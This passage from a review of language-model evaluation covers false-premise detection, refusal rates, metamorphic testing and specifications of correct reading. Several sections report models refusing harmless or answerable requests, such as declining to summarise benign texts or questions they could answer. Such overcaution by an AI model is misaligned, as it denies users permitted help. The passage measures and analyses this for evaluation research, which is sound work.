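Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the language model that Apple lets developers build into apps on its devices, using 110 questions with a false premise and 150 answerable questions as controls. The model declined or challenged 30.9% of the false-premise questions and declined 0.7% of the controls. The difference between these two percentages would be about zero for a model that refuses without regard to the question, however often it refuses. The next table compares the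 percentages with Wagner's.

| Model | Flawed questions refused or contested | Sound questions refused or contested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Apple's on-device model | 30.9 | 0.7 | 30.2 |
| Llama, challenge prompt for every question | 74 | 57 | 17 |
| Llama, challenge prompt chosen by the probe | 42 | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen, challenge prompt for every question | 76 | 78 | −2 |

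The studies used different questions, so this isn't a ranking, but it shows that the first column is misleading by itself. Apple's model answers too readily, objecting to far fewer flawed questions than Llama did with the challenge prompt, but 34 of its 35 objections were justified.

The same model was too cautious on another task. It refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts (18.4%), while three other small models refused none. Controls from one task are therefore weak evidence about refusals on another.

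Pandey and colleagues also report that the three other models gave confident false answers to 7% to 26% of the false-premise questions, compared with 69% for Apple's. This comparison is weaker because a false answer counted only if the model's stated confidence was at least 80%, so a model could score better by stating lower confidence. The published comparison also omits the other models' refusal rates on the controls.

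Controls also have to resemble the flawed questions. Otherwise a model can separate the two groups by subject or style, as the word classifier did on SelfAware. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) reports a similar problem in a related task. A classifier trained to find fallacies wrongly flagged 16.6% of a benchmark's ordinary valid arguments, but 56.6% of valid arguments that matched the fallacies in form.

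*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses flawed questions, including one about the capital of an invented country, Norlandia, and control questions about real things. A harder set adds controls about real but obscure countries, such as Nauru, and real names that might sound invented, such as Vanuatu. A model that declines whenever a name is unfamiliar would handle Norlandia correctly but fail on these controls.

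### The price of refusing more

Pandey and colleagues made Apple's model decline almost every false-premise question by asking each question five times and withholding the answer if the replies disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, confident false answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. On 103 ordinary factual questions, accuracy among the answers given rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the model answered only 29 of the questions (28.2%). Wrong answers fell from 59 to 5, and right answers fell from 44 to 24.

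Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found a similar trade-off in methods for catching false premises. Many of these methods extract the assumptions behind a question and check each one before replying. Across four benchmarks and several models, the methods that handled false premises best tended to do worst on sound questions.

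Tests that gave models assumptions people had already extracted and labelled showed that the problem lay in the checking step. The table shows the percentage of these assumptions that Gemini 3 Flash judged correctly. Cancer-Myth contains questions about cancer, and Syn-QA² contains questions generated from a database of facts.

| Evidence | Cancer-Myth, false | Cancer-Myth, true | Syn-QA², false | Syn-QA², true |
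|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 32.8 | 92.3 | 74.0 |
| None, with reasoning | 98 | 21.6 | 92.3 | 71.7 |
| Web search | 96 | 31.0 | 93.7 | 76.3 |
| Web search, with reasoning | 98 | 20.7 | 93.7 | 76.0 |

A checker that called every assumption false would score 100% on false assumptions and 0% on true ones, and the Cancer-Myth results are close to that. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models rejecting assumptions they cannot prove. Doing so is a mistake in reasoning as well as tone, since a lack of proof doesn't make a claim false.

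How much these false alarms matter depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and judged about 13% to have a false premise. Suppose Llama's rates from Wagner's experiment held for 1,000 such questions, of which 130 would be flawed and 870 sound:

```
challenge prompt for every question:   0.74 × 130 =  96 justified objections

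0.57 × 870 = 496 unjustified objections

challenge prompt chosen by the probe:  0.42 × 130 =  55 justified objections

0.14 × 870 = 122 unjustified objections
```

Even with the probe, more than two thirds of the objections would be unjustified. This does not show up in Wagner's test set because half of its questions were flawed.

Wang and colleagues gave flawed questions the same 13% weight and found that asking the model to answer, with no mention of false premises, scored best. With these weights, a method that loses one point on sound questions has to gain almost seven on flawed ones to break even. They present this finding as a result about overall question answering, but their score for sound questions measures only whether the model wrongly tried to correct the user. A model that accepted a sound question and then answered it wrongly could still get full marks.

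The weighting also treats both errors as equally bad. Leaving a false belief about cancer treatment uncorrected could do far more harm than an unnecessary quibble. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that false premises may be more common in medicine. A tester has to decide how harmful each error is before saying which method is better.

### Recognising a flaw and answering anyway

A model may answer an unanswerable question because it does not detect the flaw, or because it detects the flaw but answers anyway. Du and Hu tried to separate these explanations using matched pairs of possible and impossible problems in mathematics and code. They tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the average difference between its hidden states for the two kinds of problem. Projecting new hidden states onto this difference distinguished impossible problems from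 possible ones with an average AUROC of 0.94.

The models therefore had usable information before they began to answer. But the direction was almost perpendicular to the one earlier researchers had linked to refusing harmful requests (the average cosine was 0.09, where 1 would mean the same direction). Du and Hu conclude that the models' safety training did not connect recognising an impossible problem with refusing it.

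A probe may detect a signal that the model does not use. When a problem involves division by zero, for example, the probe might detect little more than the zero in the text. Du and Hu get better evidence by changing the hidden state while the model writes. When they pushed Mistral-7B along the direction, it treated valid maths problems as invalid 33 percentage points more often than when they pushed it in a random direction. Pushing the other way removed many of its justified warnings. The effect was weaker or one-sided in several other cases, and with Qwen3-14B on mathematics, neither push worked.

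Two other papers report similar gaps. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models register whether a problem is solvable but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on 25 facts, presenting a matching falsehood for each in five ways. The model answered all 20 controls correctly and 29 of the 125 misleading prompts incorrectly. In 25 of those 29 errors, the researchers could read the true answer from the model's internal state. One way of presupposing the falsehood caused 18 errors on the 25 facts, while another way of introducing it caused three.

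These findings apply only partly to real questions with false premises. Wagner's probe reached only about 0.7 on CREPE, so even a model that acted on everything a probe can detect would miss many of them. Getting models to refuse the questions they recognise as unanswerable would help most where they already recognise them well, as in mathematics and code.

### Results for stronger models

The models in these experiments are mostly small. BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, tests larger ones with 100 questions that combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Three language models judge whether each reply clearly rejects the question, partly challenges it or accepts it. According to Arena, a site that compares AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, Qwen 3.5 78%, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%.

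All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that dismissed every question would get the top score. The scoring also doesn't separate noticing a problem from refusing to engage. An independent critique, *BullshitBench v2*, searched the 3,242 replies that the judges had marked as accepting nonsense and found explicit signs in about 6% that the model had recognised the problem. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it. Such a reply could still mislead the user, so a low mark is defensible, but the mark doesn't show that the model failed to notice the problem.

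The same problem complicates the evidence on step-by-step reasoning. *AbstentionBench*, which covers 20 datasets and 20 models, reports that training models to reason reduced their tendency to decline to answer by 24% on average. According to the critique of BullshitBench, 11 models did worse on that benchmark with more reasoning, 8 did better and 6 showed no clear change. The critique attributes part of the harm to longer replies, in which an answer can outweigh the objection. In Wang and colleagues' checks, however, reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash reject more true assumptions. Reasoning seems to make a model pursue its assigned task harder, whether that is answering a question or finding fault with it.

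*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports success rates of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the company's own test of false premises. These rates also can't show good judgement without a matching figure for questions with true premises.

Strong models also miss many flaws in ordinary requests. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 faulty requests for recommendations. In one, a user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue does not list type sizes. The model should say so instead of inventing a size. Across ten types of fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 60.0%, GPT-5.5 59.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.0%. Models did worst on requests that left out necessary information. A language model wrote each faulty request together with a closely matched sound version, the kind of control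 BullshitBench lacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91% on technical nonsense but 58% here, which suggests that how well a model detects one kind of flaw is a poor guide to how well it detects another.

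## How often the expectation itself is wrong

Some tests in earlier sections failed models for defensible answers, such as different replies about "quiet" and "silent" aeroplanes. Cho and colleagues measured how common such false alarms are. They searched 1,024 papers published up to June 2024, kept 44 that stated their metamorphic relations, and extracted 191 relations for 24 language tasks. They ran 36 of these relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 (an open model), then read several hundred of the failures to check whether the model was at fault.

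### From a source input to a flagged violation

The source inputs were 1,000 examples from each of four labelled datasets. The tasks were question answering with a passage, entailment, sentiment analysis and relation extraction, in which a model names the relation between two people or things in a text.

A program applies the perturbation to a source input to produce a follow-up input. Ordinary code handles simple changes, such as adding spaces or a random sentence. For harder ones, such as paraphrasing, the researchers had Hermes 2 rewrite the text. If the input has two parts, such as a passage and a question, the program can change the first, the second or both, which gives three follow-up inputs. The instructions to the tested model stay the same. The model answers the source and the follow-up, and the program checks whether the two answers relate as expected. The researchers ran 561,267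 of these tests.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a software tool and gives an example of its use. The passage defines a cirque as the area in which a glacier forms, and the question asks which geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it can't answer. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the original input and "cirque" after the software added random spaces. Spaces don't affect the meaning, so one of the answers must be wrong. The researchers write that "unknown" is correct because cirques form glaciers and not the reverse. But glaciers do carve cirques, so "unknown" is right only because the passage doesn't say so.

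The rule for comparing answers depends on the task. Entailment labels must match exactly, and sentiment scores count as equal if they are within 0.1 of each other. For free text, a small language model rates how similar the two answers are in meaning. Answers rated 0.8 or higher count as equivalent, and those rated 0.4 or lower count as different. Two answers rated 0.6 would therefore fail both a test that expects the same answer and one that expects a different answer. The researchers set these thresholds by hand on preliminary results, choosing values that kept 75% of the real faults, so the rule misses some real faults.

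### What the 18% and the 11% count

On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. Question answering had the lowest rate of the four tasks, at 12%, and relation extraction the highest, at 32%. GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests, compared with 18% for Llama 3 and 21% for Hermes 2.

Because the datasets had answer keys, the researchers could also check whether each source answer was right. The table shows approximate shares of all tests, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

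| | Relation held | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Source answer right | 53% | 11% |
| Source answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

The paper's introduction describes the 11% as failures that testing with labels missed. The 11% is a share of all tests, not of failures, and makes up about half of the violations. In these cases the source answer matched the answer key, so any mistake was probably in the answer to the follow-up.

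However, labels could have caught many of these mistakes too. If a relation correctly predicts the same answer for both inputs, the source's label also applies to the follow-up, so a tester could score the follow-up against it. The 11% therefore measures what a tester misses by scoring only the source inputs. The method's main advantage is on unlabelled text.

The 27% are wrong answers that did not violate the relations, usually because the model made a similar mistake both times. In question answering, the source answer was wrong in 24% of tests and the relation was violated in only 3%, so the tests flagged about one in eight wrong source answers.

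### Real faults among the violations

The results section reports that 62% of the violations checked manually were real faults. The introduction gives this as "an average true positive (FP) rate of around 60%", which is ambiguous because FP usually stands for false positive, or false alarm. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026), a magazine column by one of the researchers, also gives a true positive rate of about 62%. "True positive rate" often means the share of all real faults that a test catches, but here it means the share of violations that are real faults.

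For 1,000 tests, the average rates give:

```
violations:     1,000 × 0.18  =  180
real faults:      180 × 0.62  =  112
false alarms:     180 − 112   =   68
```

The tests would therefore expose real faults in about 11% of cases, not 18%. If the 60% had referred to false alarms, only 72 of the 180 violations would have been real.

The figure of 112 is reliable only if the checked violations were typical, and they probably weren't. The researchers took three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that models almost never violated counted as much as one that they violated 80% of the time. (The sample size is 937 in the introduction and 967 in the results section. The design allows at most 972.) When the researchers repeated all 99,099 violated tests until each had run ten times, 28% failed every time. In the manually checked sample, the share was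 21% for real faults and 23% for false alarms. If the sample were representative, those two shares would be on either side of 28%, or close to it.

For question answering alone, 1,000 tests would produce about 120 violations. At the average rate, 74 of these would be real, but the actual number is probably lower because false alarms were more common in the two tasks with free-text answers.

Cho and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate of 38%, which they generously call comparable to the rates in earlier work on language systems. They list the lowest and highest rates from 15 earlier studies, and in 13 of these the highest rate was no more than 38%. The four studies of question answering reported rates between 0% and 38%. The comparison is loose, since each study chose its own relations and some may have chosen safer ones, but it suggests that testers can achieve false-alarm rates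 below 38%.

### Why the alarms were false

The expectation was most often wrong because of the perturbation, which either changed the meaning when the test expected the same answer or changed too little when the test expected a different one. In one case, a program that introduces spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. The researchers give this as an example of changing too much, though some readers would still guess the word from the rest of the question. How much misspelling is acceptable depends on the reader the tester has in mind. GPT-4's success at restoring scrambled words, described earlier, suggests that a model can sometimes interpret more heavily misspelled text than a person can.

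Many of the other false alarms came from comparing answers too strictly. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the program treated "unknown" and a reply with a similar meaning as different answers. In relation extraction, 24% arose because a question had more than one right answer. For example, both "son" and "successor" correctly describe the relation between Charles I and Charles II.

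The researchers had a separate label for violations where the perturbation and the comparison both worked but the relation made no sense for that input. They applied it once, to a change of tense.

The label is narrow, so the count of one case in 967 may understate how often expectations are wrong. The researchers give the example of replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review. The words are synonyms, but "superb" is stronger, so a model can correctly raise its sentiment score. A judge could blame the perturbation for changing the meaning, or the relation for treating synonyms as interchangeable. Zheng and colleagues use almost the same replacement, "good" to "excellent", to illustrate a reasonable relation. The expectation is sound in their example because the model only has to choose between positive, neutral and negative, and both words are clearly positive, but it would not be sound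 for a fine-grained score.

This ambiguity hardly exists in conventional software, where a relation such as the one about reversed routes is exact. Cho and colleagues write that in language, a relation is more of a guideline that testers can carry out in many ways. The model receives only the resulting text, so if that text doesn't justify the expected answer, the expectation was wrong for that test, even if the relation sounds reasonable in general. By this broader standard, wrong expectations were the main cause of false alarms.

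Nobody checked the tests that the models passed, so the study can't show how often the expectation was wrong overall. A model can satisfy a wrong expectation by making a mistake. In the harbour passage, reordering the sentences can change who came second. A model that kept its old answer would then be wrong but would still pass a test that requires the same answer.

Repeating a test filters out only some false alarms. Of those caused by the perturbation, 46% recurred in all ten runs, because the faulty input stayed the same. Between 0% and 11% of those caused by the comparison did so, because the model often worded its answer differently from run to run. A tester who kept only the violations that recurred every time would keep 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms, so the proportion of false alarms would not fall.

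Terragni suggests running the same tests whenever the model or the prompt changes and watching for a shift in the failure rate, which doesn't require sorting the violations. This works if the number of false alarms stays roughly constant. The number caused by bad perturbations might, since the inputs don't change, but the number caused by the comparison might not. For example, if a new version of a model phrases its refusals in more varied ways, its failure rate could rise even though its reading comprehension is as good as before.

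### The same change with different expectations

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, in *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*, publish all 191 relations online and invite others to add to them. Most relations expect the same output after the change, but the expectation often depends on the task:

| Perturbation | Task | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Change the tense | Question answering | Different |
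| Change the tense | Sentiment analysis | Same |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | Sentiment analysis | Stronger |
| Reverse the case of every letter | Sentiment analysis | Same |
| Swap "before" and "after" | Question answering | Different |
| Reverse the order of the passage's sentences | Question answering with a passage | Same |
| Add an irrelevant option | Multiple-choice question answering | Same |

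According to the two entries about tense, changing the tense should change the answer to a question but not the sentiment of a review. The expectation for reviews seems sensible, since "the plot dragged" is as negative as "the plot drags". The expectation for questions usually holds, as with "Who is the mayor?" and "Who was the mayor?", but it fails when the question is about a single event. "Who reaches the harbour first?" has the same answer as "Who reached the harbour first?"

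In their own experiment, Cho and colleagues took the relation about tense from sentiment analysis, which requires the output to stay the same, and applied it to the other three tasks, including question answering. The catalogue's entry for questions requires the output to change. The models violated the relation in only 10% of tests across the three tasks, so most of the passes would have been failures if the researchers had expected different outputs. Both expectations may be right in different cases, because the catalogue's entry concerns questions without a passage, and a passage often makes clear which event a question is about. However, the entry does not state this condition.

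The two entries about capitals can also conflict. If a review is entirely in lower case, reversing the case of every letter puts the whole text in capitals, including the nouns and adjectives. Under one entry the sentiment should stay the same, but under the other, capitalising the nouns and adjectives should strengthen it. A tester could argue that capitals emphasise a word only when the surrounding words are in lower case, but the catalogue doesn't include that argument either.

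The relation about adding an irrelevant option resembles the monotonicity expectation but is stricter. Under monotonicity, a model may change individual answers as long as its accuracy doesn't drop. This relation requires the same answer to every question, even if the first answer was wrong. That is reasonable for a reader who knows the answer, since an irrelevant option gives that reader no reason to reconsider. The relation also depends on the added option being wrong, but an off-topic option can be right. Song and Park's test with city names showed that "Paris" is a good answer to "Which of these is not part of an atom?"

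This relation was not among the 36 in the experiment, so the study provides no failure rate for it. Zheng and colleagues report that Haq and Cabot used it, along with reordered options and other changes, on questions from 30 certification exams for software testers. Haq and Cabot wanted to distinguish models that understood the subject from those that had memorised the questions.

### The most dependable relations

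Cho and colleagues recommend that developers start with relations that models often violate and that produce few false alarms. They name three such relations and separately mention that inserting words and changing capitalisation worked well on several tasks. The last column of the table follows from the sampling design, which allowed three violations per model and task.

| Relation | Expected output | Tests violated | Violations checked, at most |
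|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words | Same | 17% | 36 |
| Change capitalisation | Same | 10% | 36 |
| Swap two entities whose relation runs one way | Opposite relation | 80% | 9 |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | Stronger sentiment | 21% | 9 |

The evidence is better for the first two, which the researchers tried on all four tasks. Nine violations are too few to show that a relation is dependable. If 70% of a relation's violations were real, a sample of nine would still contain nine real ones about 4% of the time, and eight or nine about 20% of the time.

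There are other reasons to doubt the last two. It is hard to dispute, for instance, that swapping entities should turn "father" into "son". But elsewhere in the paper, Cho and colleagues suggest that this relation's unusually high failure rate is partly due to questions with several right answers, which their comparison may mark as failures. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a low rate of false alarms.

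The relation about nouns and adjectives in capitals assumes that capitals signal emphasis. Many people read them that way, and a judge who does will find few false alarms. But a model that gives "a TOUCHING FILM" the same score as "a touching film" has made a mistake only if its users also read capitals as emphasis. The relation's low rate of false alarms may therefore reflect the judges' acceptance of the expectation rather than errors by the model.

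### Generating and checking relations automatically

*LLMORPH* implements the same 36 relations and reports the same experiment, but offers no new way to find or validate relations. It lets testers attach conditions, called verifications, to a relation and marks a test as invalid if the inputs or outputs break them. This could prevent some false alarms, but somebody has to think of the condition first. By default, the software also uses the model under test to rewrite the inputs. If the model treats two sentences as equivalent when they aren't, it may write a paraphrase that changes the meaning and then give the same answer to both versions, and the test will pass.

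Zheng and colleagues' survey of 93 studies covers more ambitious attempts to have language models propose relations. Luu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to propose relations for nine systems. Some were correct, but many were vague, unjustifiable or wrong. In a later evaluation on 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed relations that human testers had overlooked, along with plausible but incorrect ones.

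Methods that add checks have done better. In SVPrompt-MR, the model checks its own proposals and experts send corrections. The method found all 44 relations that experts had identified, and 24 more, for a program used in the safety design of cooling systems. Cañizares and colleagues combined a model that proposes tests with others that evaluate and fix them, and applied this to data centres, autonomous vehicles and automata (simple abstract machines). They reported that over 99% of the follow-up inputs were correct. A follow-up input counts as correct if the change to the original input was made properly, so this figure does not measure whether the relation was valid.

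These results come mostly from fields where a tester can compare a relation with a specification, a program or the laws of physics. Mistakes are common even there. Zheng and colleagues mention a study of tools for detecting software defects, which found that many published perturbations meant to preserve a program's behaviour actually changed it. The survey reports no comparable success for tests of natural language. It describes a validation of the MTF library in which the quality of both the perturbations and the comparisons varied substantially between languages and in unusual cases.

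Zheng and colleagues conclude that automation may shift the bottleneck from producing relations to validating them. A relation that is too weak misses failures, and one that is too strong raises false alarms. They propose having experts review the candidates, having testers check them against known constraints, using several models to criticise each other's proposals, and giving each relation a confidence rating. They also want public collections to record each relation's assumptions and known limits, which would help with entries such as the one on tense. These are proposals for future work, and the survey doesn't report how well they would reduce false alarms in question answering.

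*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example from conventional software, in which a language model wrote a test for a program that reads YAML, a format for configuration files. The test required that adding spaces at the end of a file leave its content unchanged. This is usually true, but some YAML text blocks keep those spaces as content, so the test reported faults in a program that was working correctly. When the researchers showed ChatGPT some of the false alarms, it repaired the test for similar inputs, but other false alarms remained.

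The researchers could show that the relation was wrong by checking the YAML specification, but a tester who doubts a relation about tense or paraphrase has no such document.

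## Specifying what a correct reader would do

The counterpart of a software specification would be a reference model of correct reading, which states explicitly what information a competent reader would use and what they would answer for a given input. Few researchers have tried to write one. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) lists what an ideal system would answer with each kind of context. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) specifies both the answer and the information a system should use to reach it. Both papers came after an argument that testers should first decide what there is to understand in a text.

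### What there is to understand in a story

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, object that dataset builders look for questions that seem difficult without first asking what a reader should take from the passage. They compare this to training as a sprinter by copying whichever gym exercises look hard. Question writers also tend to skip what they find obvious, even though a model may not know it.

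For stories, they propose a "template of understanding" with four groups of questions, based on research into what human readers pay attention to:

- Spatial: where are people and things, and where do events happen?
- Temporal: what happens, and in what order?
- Causal: how does one event lead to another?
- Motivational: how do beliefs, desires and emotions lead to actions?

An annotator answers these questions for a particular story, and the answers form its "record of understanding". In one example, a dog called Rover runs out into the rain and then straight back inside. The annotator has to explain why Rover ran inside instead of staying out. The annotator records that Rover was outside, that it was raining, that things outside get rained on and things inside do not, and that most dogs prefer to stay dry.

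A record for the harbour passage would list the arrival times: Marta at 8:30, Jonas at 8:40, Elena at 8:50 and Anton at 9:00. It would also include the reason Anton ran, which was that the ferry was leaving. A tester could use the record to work out which answers should change when a sentence moves.

To try out the idea, Dunietz and colleagues wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE. They arranged the questions in 98 groups, each asking for the same information in at least two ways. They gave the questions to XLNet, a 2019 language model that scored 81.75% on the ordinary RACE questions, and to two colleagues without technical degrees.

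| | XLNet | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 37% | 96% | 15% |
| Whole groups | 20% | 93% | 4% |

A group counts as right only if the model answers every version correctly. XLNet got 37% of individual versions right and 20% of pairs. It would have got about 14% of pairs right (0.37 × 0.37) if its success on one version were unrelated to its success on the other, and 37% if it always got both or neither right. The 20% result suggests that many of its right answers depended on the wording.

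The low scores are weaker evidence that XLNet lacks the four kinds of understanding. The question writers made the distractors tricky by using words from the passage and small changes that reversed the meaning, so the questions had some of the difficulty that Dunietz and colleagues criticise in other datasets. They also present the template only as a lower bound, and it leaves out a story's message, for example.

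### What to answer with each kind of context

The template does not cover a reader who already knows the answer, or whose passage is wrong. Shaier and colleagues cover these cases by separating known facts from unknown ones. A fact counts as known if the system answers the question correctly without any context. The table gives their requirements. "Noise" is an added string of irrelevant words, and an altered passage is the original with a different answer substituted.

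| Context | Fact known | Fact unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | Right answer | Right answer |
| Original passage with noise | Right answer | Right answer |
| Altered passage | The passage's new answer | The passage's new answer |
| Altered passage with noise | The passage's new answer | The passage's new answer |
| No passage | Right answer | Wrong answer or "unanswerable" |
| Irrelevant passage | Right answer | Same reply as with no passage |

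The row for no passage is true by definition, because the researchers use it to decide which facts count as known. They put the passage first when it conflicts with what a system has learned, because facts change. A system that learned that Barack Obama was president should answer "Joe Biden" if the passage names Biden as the current president.

Shah and colleagues expect a model to choose only an answer the context supports. This reading expectation agrees with the first four rows but conflicts with the last two whenever the fact is known. For example, if somebody supplies the harbour passage and asks for the capital of France, Shaier and colleagues want "Paris", but the reading expectation rules that answer out because the passage doesn't support it. Shah and colleagues also counted a high score with blank contexts as a failure. Under the newer rules, such a score is desirable because an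 ideal system has as much knowledge as possible.

Both rules are reasonable for some uses, since someone searching a contract wants to know what it says, while someone with a general question wants the correct answer. Shaier and colleagues apply their rules only to questions about general knowledge. They exclude datasets such as RACE, whose questions are about a particular passage, reasoning that a model without the passage could answer them only by chance. But Shah and colleagues' RoBERTa model scored well above chance on RACE without the passages, so the two kinds of question are less distinct than Shaier and colleagues assume.

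### How systems measured up

Shaier and colleagues say they evaluated 15 systems on five datasets, though their results tables list 14. Six were small models that chose between options, and the rest wrote their answers. The next table shows results for two of the six on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. Each figure is the percentage of answers that matched the required one, and the last row shows how often the system repeated the answer it gave without a passage.

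| Context | BERT, known | BERT, unknown | DistilBERT, known | DistilBERT, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 97.4 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Original passage with noise | 56.5 | 46.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Altered passage | 63.1 | 69.7 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| Altered passage with noise | 29.8 | 34.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Irrelevant passage | 82.8 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 61.7 |

DistilBERT's 4.0% is a worst case. It is far below the chance level of 25% because a program searches for the noise words that most reduce the probability of the right option, rather than picking them at random.

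All six models followed the altered SciQ passages less often when they had learned the original fact, which suggests that memory interfered. The difference was only 3 to 7 points, however, and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, it appeared in only four of the six models. Even when it had not learned the fact, BERT failed to follow 30% of the altered SciQ passages. Flawed passages may explain some of these failures. The researchers deleted the answer, had DistilBERT fill the blank, and rejected a replacement only if it was identical to the original. If DistilBERT had replaced "physician" with "doctor", the test would have treated two correct options as conflicting answers.

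Shaier and colleagues also report that systems easily misled by noise tend to follow altered passages better, perhaps because they attend to everything in the context. DistilBERT and BERT fit this pattern on SciQ, but on MedMCQA, ALBERT was hurt most by noise and followed altered passages least often. *CUB* (2025) reports a similar trade-off with a different measure. On a dataset of altered facts, models with a stronger memory of a fact did better with irrelevant contexts (a correlation of about 0.36) and worse with contradictory ones (−0.44).

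The paper's introduction says that systems that resist noise also keep their answers when the passage is irrelevant, but its abstract says that this is not necessarily so. On the known SciQ questions, the six models rank in the same order on both measures, except that the top two swap.

### Separating knowledge from luck

All of these comparisons depend on correctly identifying what a system knows. In a four-option test, a lucky guess counts as knowledge. BERT answered 52.7% of the SciQ questions without a passage. If it knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest at random, then:

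```
k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.527

k = 0.369
```

The other 15.8 points, or 30% of BERT's "known" facts, would be lucky guesses. The problem is much worse on MedMCQA, where RoBERTa got 28.7% without a passage. By the same calculation, about five sixths of its "known" facts would be lucky guesses. ALBERT got 22.7%, which is below chance. For these models, whether a medical fact is classed as known depends largely on luck. Shaier and colleagues acknowledge that guessing may have skewed their results.

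For systems that write their answers, the error is in the opposite direction. GPT-4 supposedly knew 8.7% of the answers in SQuAD, and averaged only 13.4% when it had the passage. The researchers gave credit only for exact matches, so a correct answer inside a full sentence scored zero. Two annotators read 100 of GPT-3.5's replies and found that 28 answered the question, far more than had counted as exact matches. They also judged that 69 of 100 SQuAD questions had a unique answer that someone could give without the passage. The published GPT scores are therefore very weak evidence of how those models use context.

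Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, use a stricter test. They ask each question ten times without context, and count the fact as known if at least seven replies are right and as unknown if none are. They exclude questions with one to six right replies. This removes most lucky guesses, but also the cases where it is hardest to say whether a reader should trust its memory.

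### Versions for large language models

Kim and colleagues come closest to a behavioural specification for current language models. Their rules match those of Shaier and colleagues when the model knows the fact or the passage is informative. When the model doesn't know the fact and the passage doesn't help, Kim and colleagues accept only a refusal, whereas Shaier and colleagues also tolerate a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also include passages that a search engine found for the question but that don't contain the answer. The irrelevant passages in Shaier and colleagues' study were random, which is probably the easiest kind to ignore. Kukreja and colleagues likewise describe a "now-standard" division of contexts that separates related passages from irrelevant ones.

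In one version of the test, the prompt instructed the model to reply "unanswerable" if the context was unhelpful and it did not know the answer. When the passage was uninformative, Llama-3 70B still declined 43.3% of the questions it could answer from memory. Stating the expected behaviour in the prompt has the advantage that these refusals clearly count as failures. When a passage contradicted a known fact, most of the model's errors were answers from memory rather than from the passage.

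When following the prompt, Llama-2 7B gave wrong answers in 30% of its replies on TriviaQA and had an accuracy of 54%. Training it on 4,000 examples covering all the combinations reduced wrong answers to 11% and raised accuracy to 60%. In unfamiliar fields, however, the trained models more often declined to answer questions they had been able to answer.

Kim and colleagues assume that the passage is always true. Without that assumption, the rule that the answer should follow the passage is hard to defend. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives this example of a conflict: "The capital of France is London. What's the capital of France?" Under the rule in the table, the ideal answer is "London". A competent reader would more likely say "Paris", but might well accept a passage that names a new president, because presidents change often and capitals rarely do. The table doesn't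 account for this difference.

Later papers differ on what a model should do when the context conflicts with its memory. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) says the model should rely on its memory when the context may be misleading, and on the context when its memory may be out of date. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) rejects any fixed rule, because methods that always follow the context do very badly when it is wrong. Its system estimates how reliable the context is for each question and shows both answers when it cannot decide. One of the prompts in *FutureBench* (2026) asks the model to choose between trusting the context, using its own knowledge and replying "NOT_SUPPORTED". *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) looks beyond the answer to whether the model accepts a false text, pushes back or otherwise shows that it has noticed the conflict.

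For irrelevant passages, probability theory supplies a more exact requirement. If H is the hypothesis that an answer is right and E is a piece of irrelevant evidence, then a reader's confidence should not move:

```
P(H | E) = P(H)
```

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested language models against this rule. The models' confidence and accuracy stayed closer to their no-evidence values when the irrelevant text came from a completely different field than when it came from the same field, though every text had some effect. Text from the same field can contain real clues, so a small change in confidence there is not necessarily a mistake.

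### How a reader should reach the answer

A model can meet all of these requirements without reading in any ordinary sense. Ray Choudhury and colleagues raise this objection against Dunietz and colleagues, whose test also checks only answers. In one of their examples, the passage says that Leo Strauss was a philosopher, that "He was born in Germany" and that he wrote *Thoughts on Machiavelli*. The question is where the author of that book was born. A careful reader works out that "He" is Strauss, but a model could get the same answer by picking a place name close to the word "born".

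They therefore propose that a system has human-level competence at a task only if it meets three conditions:

- It performs the task correctly.
- It relies mainly on information that a competent human speaker would also find relevant.
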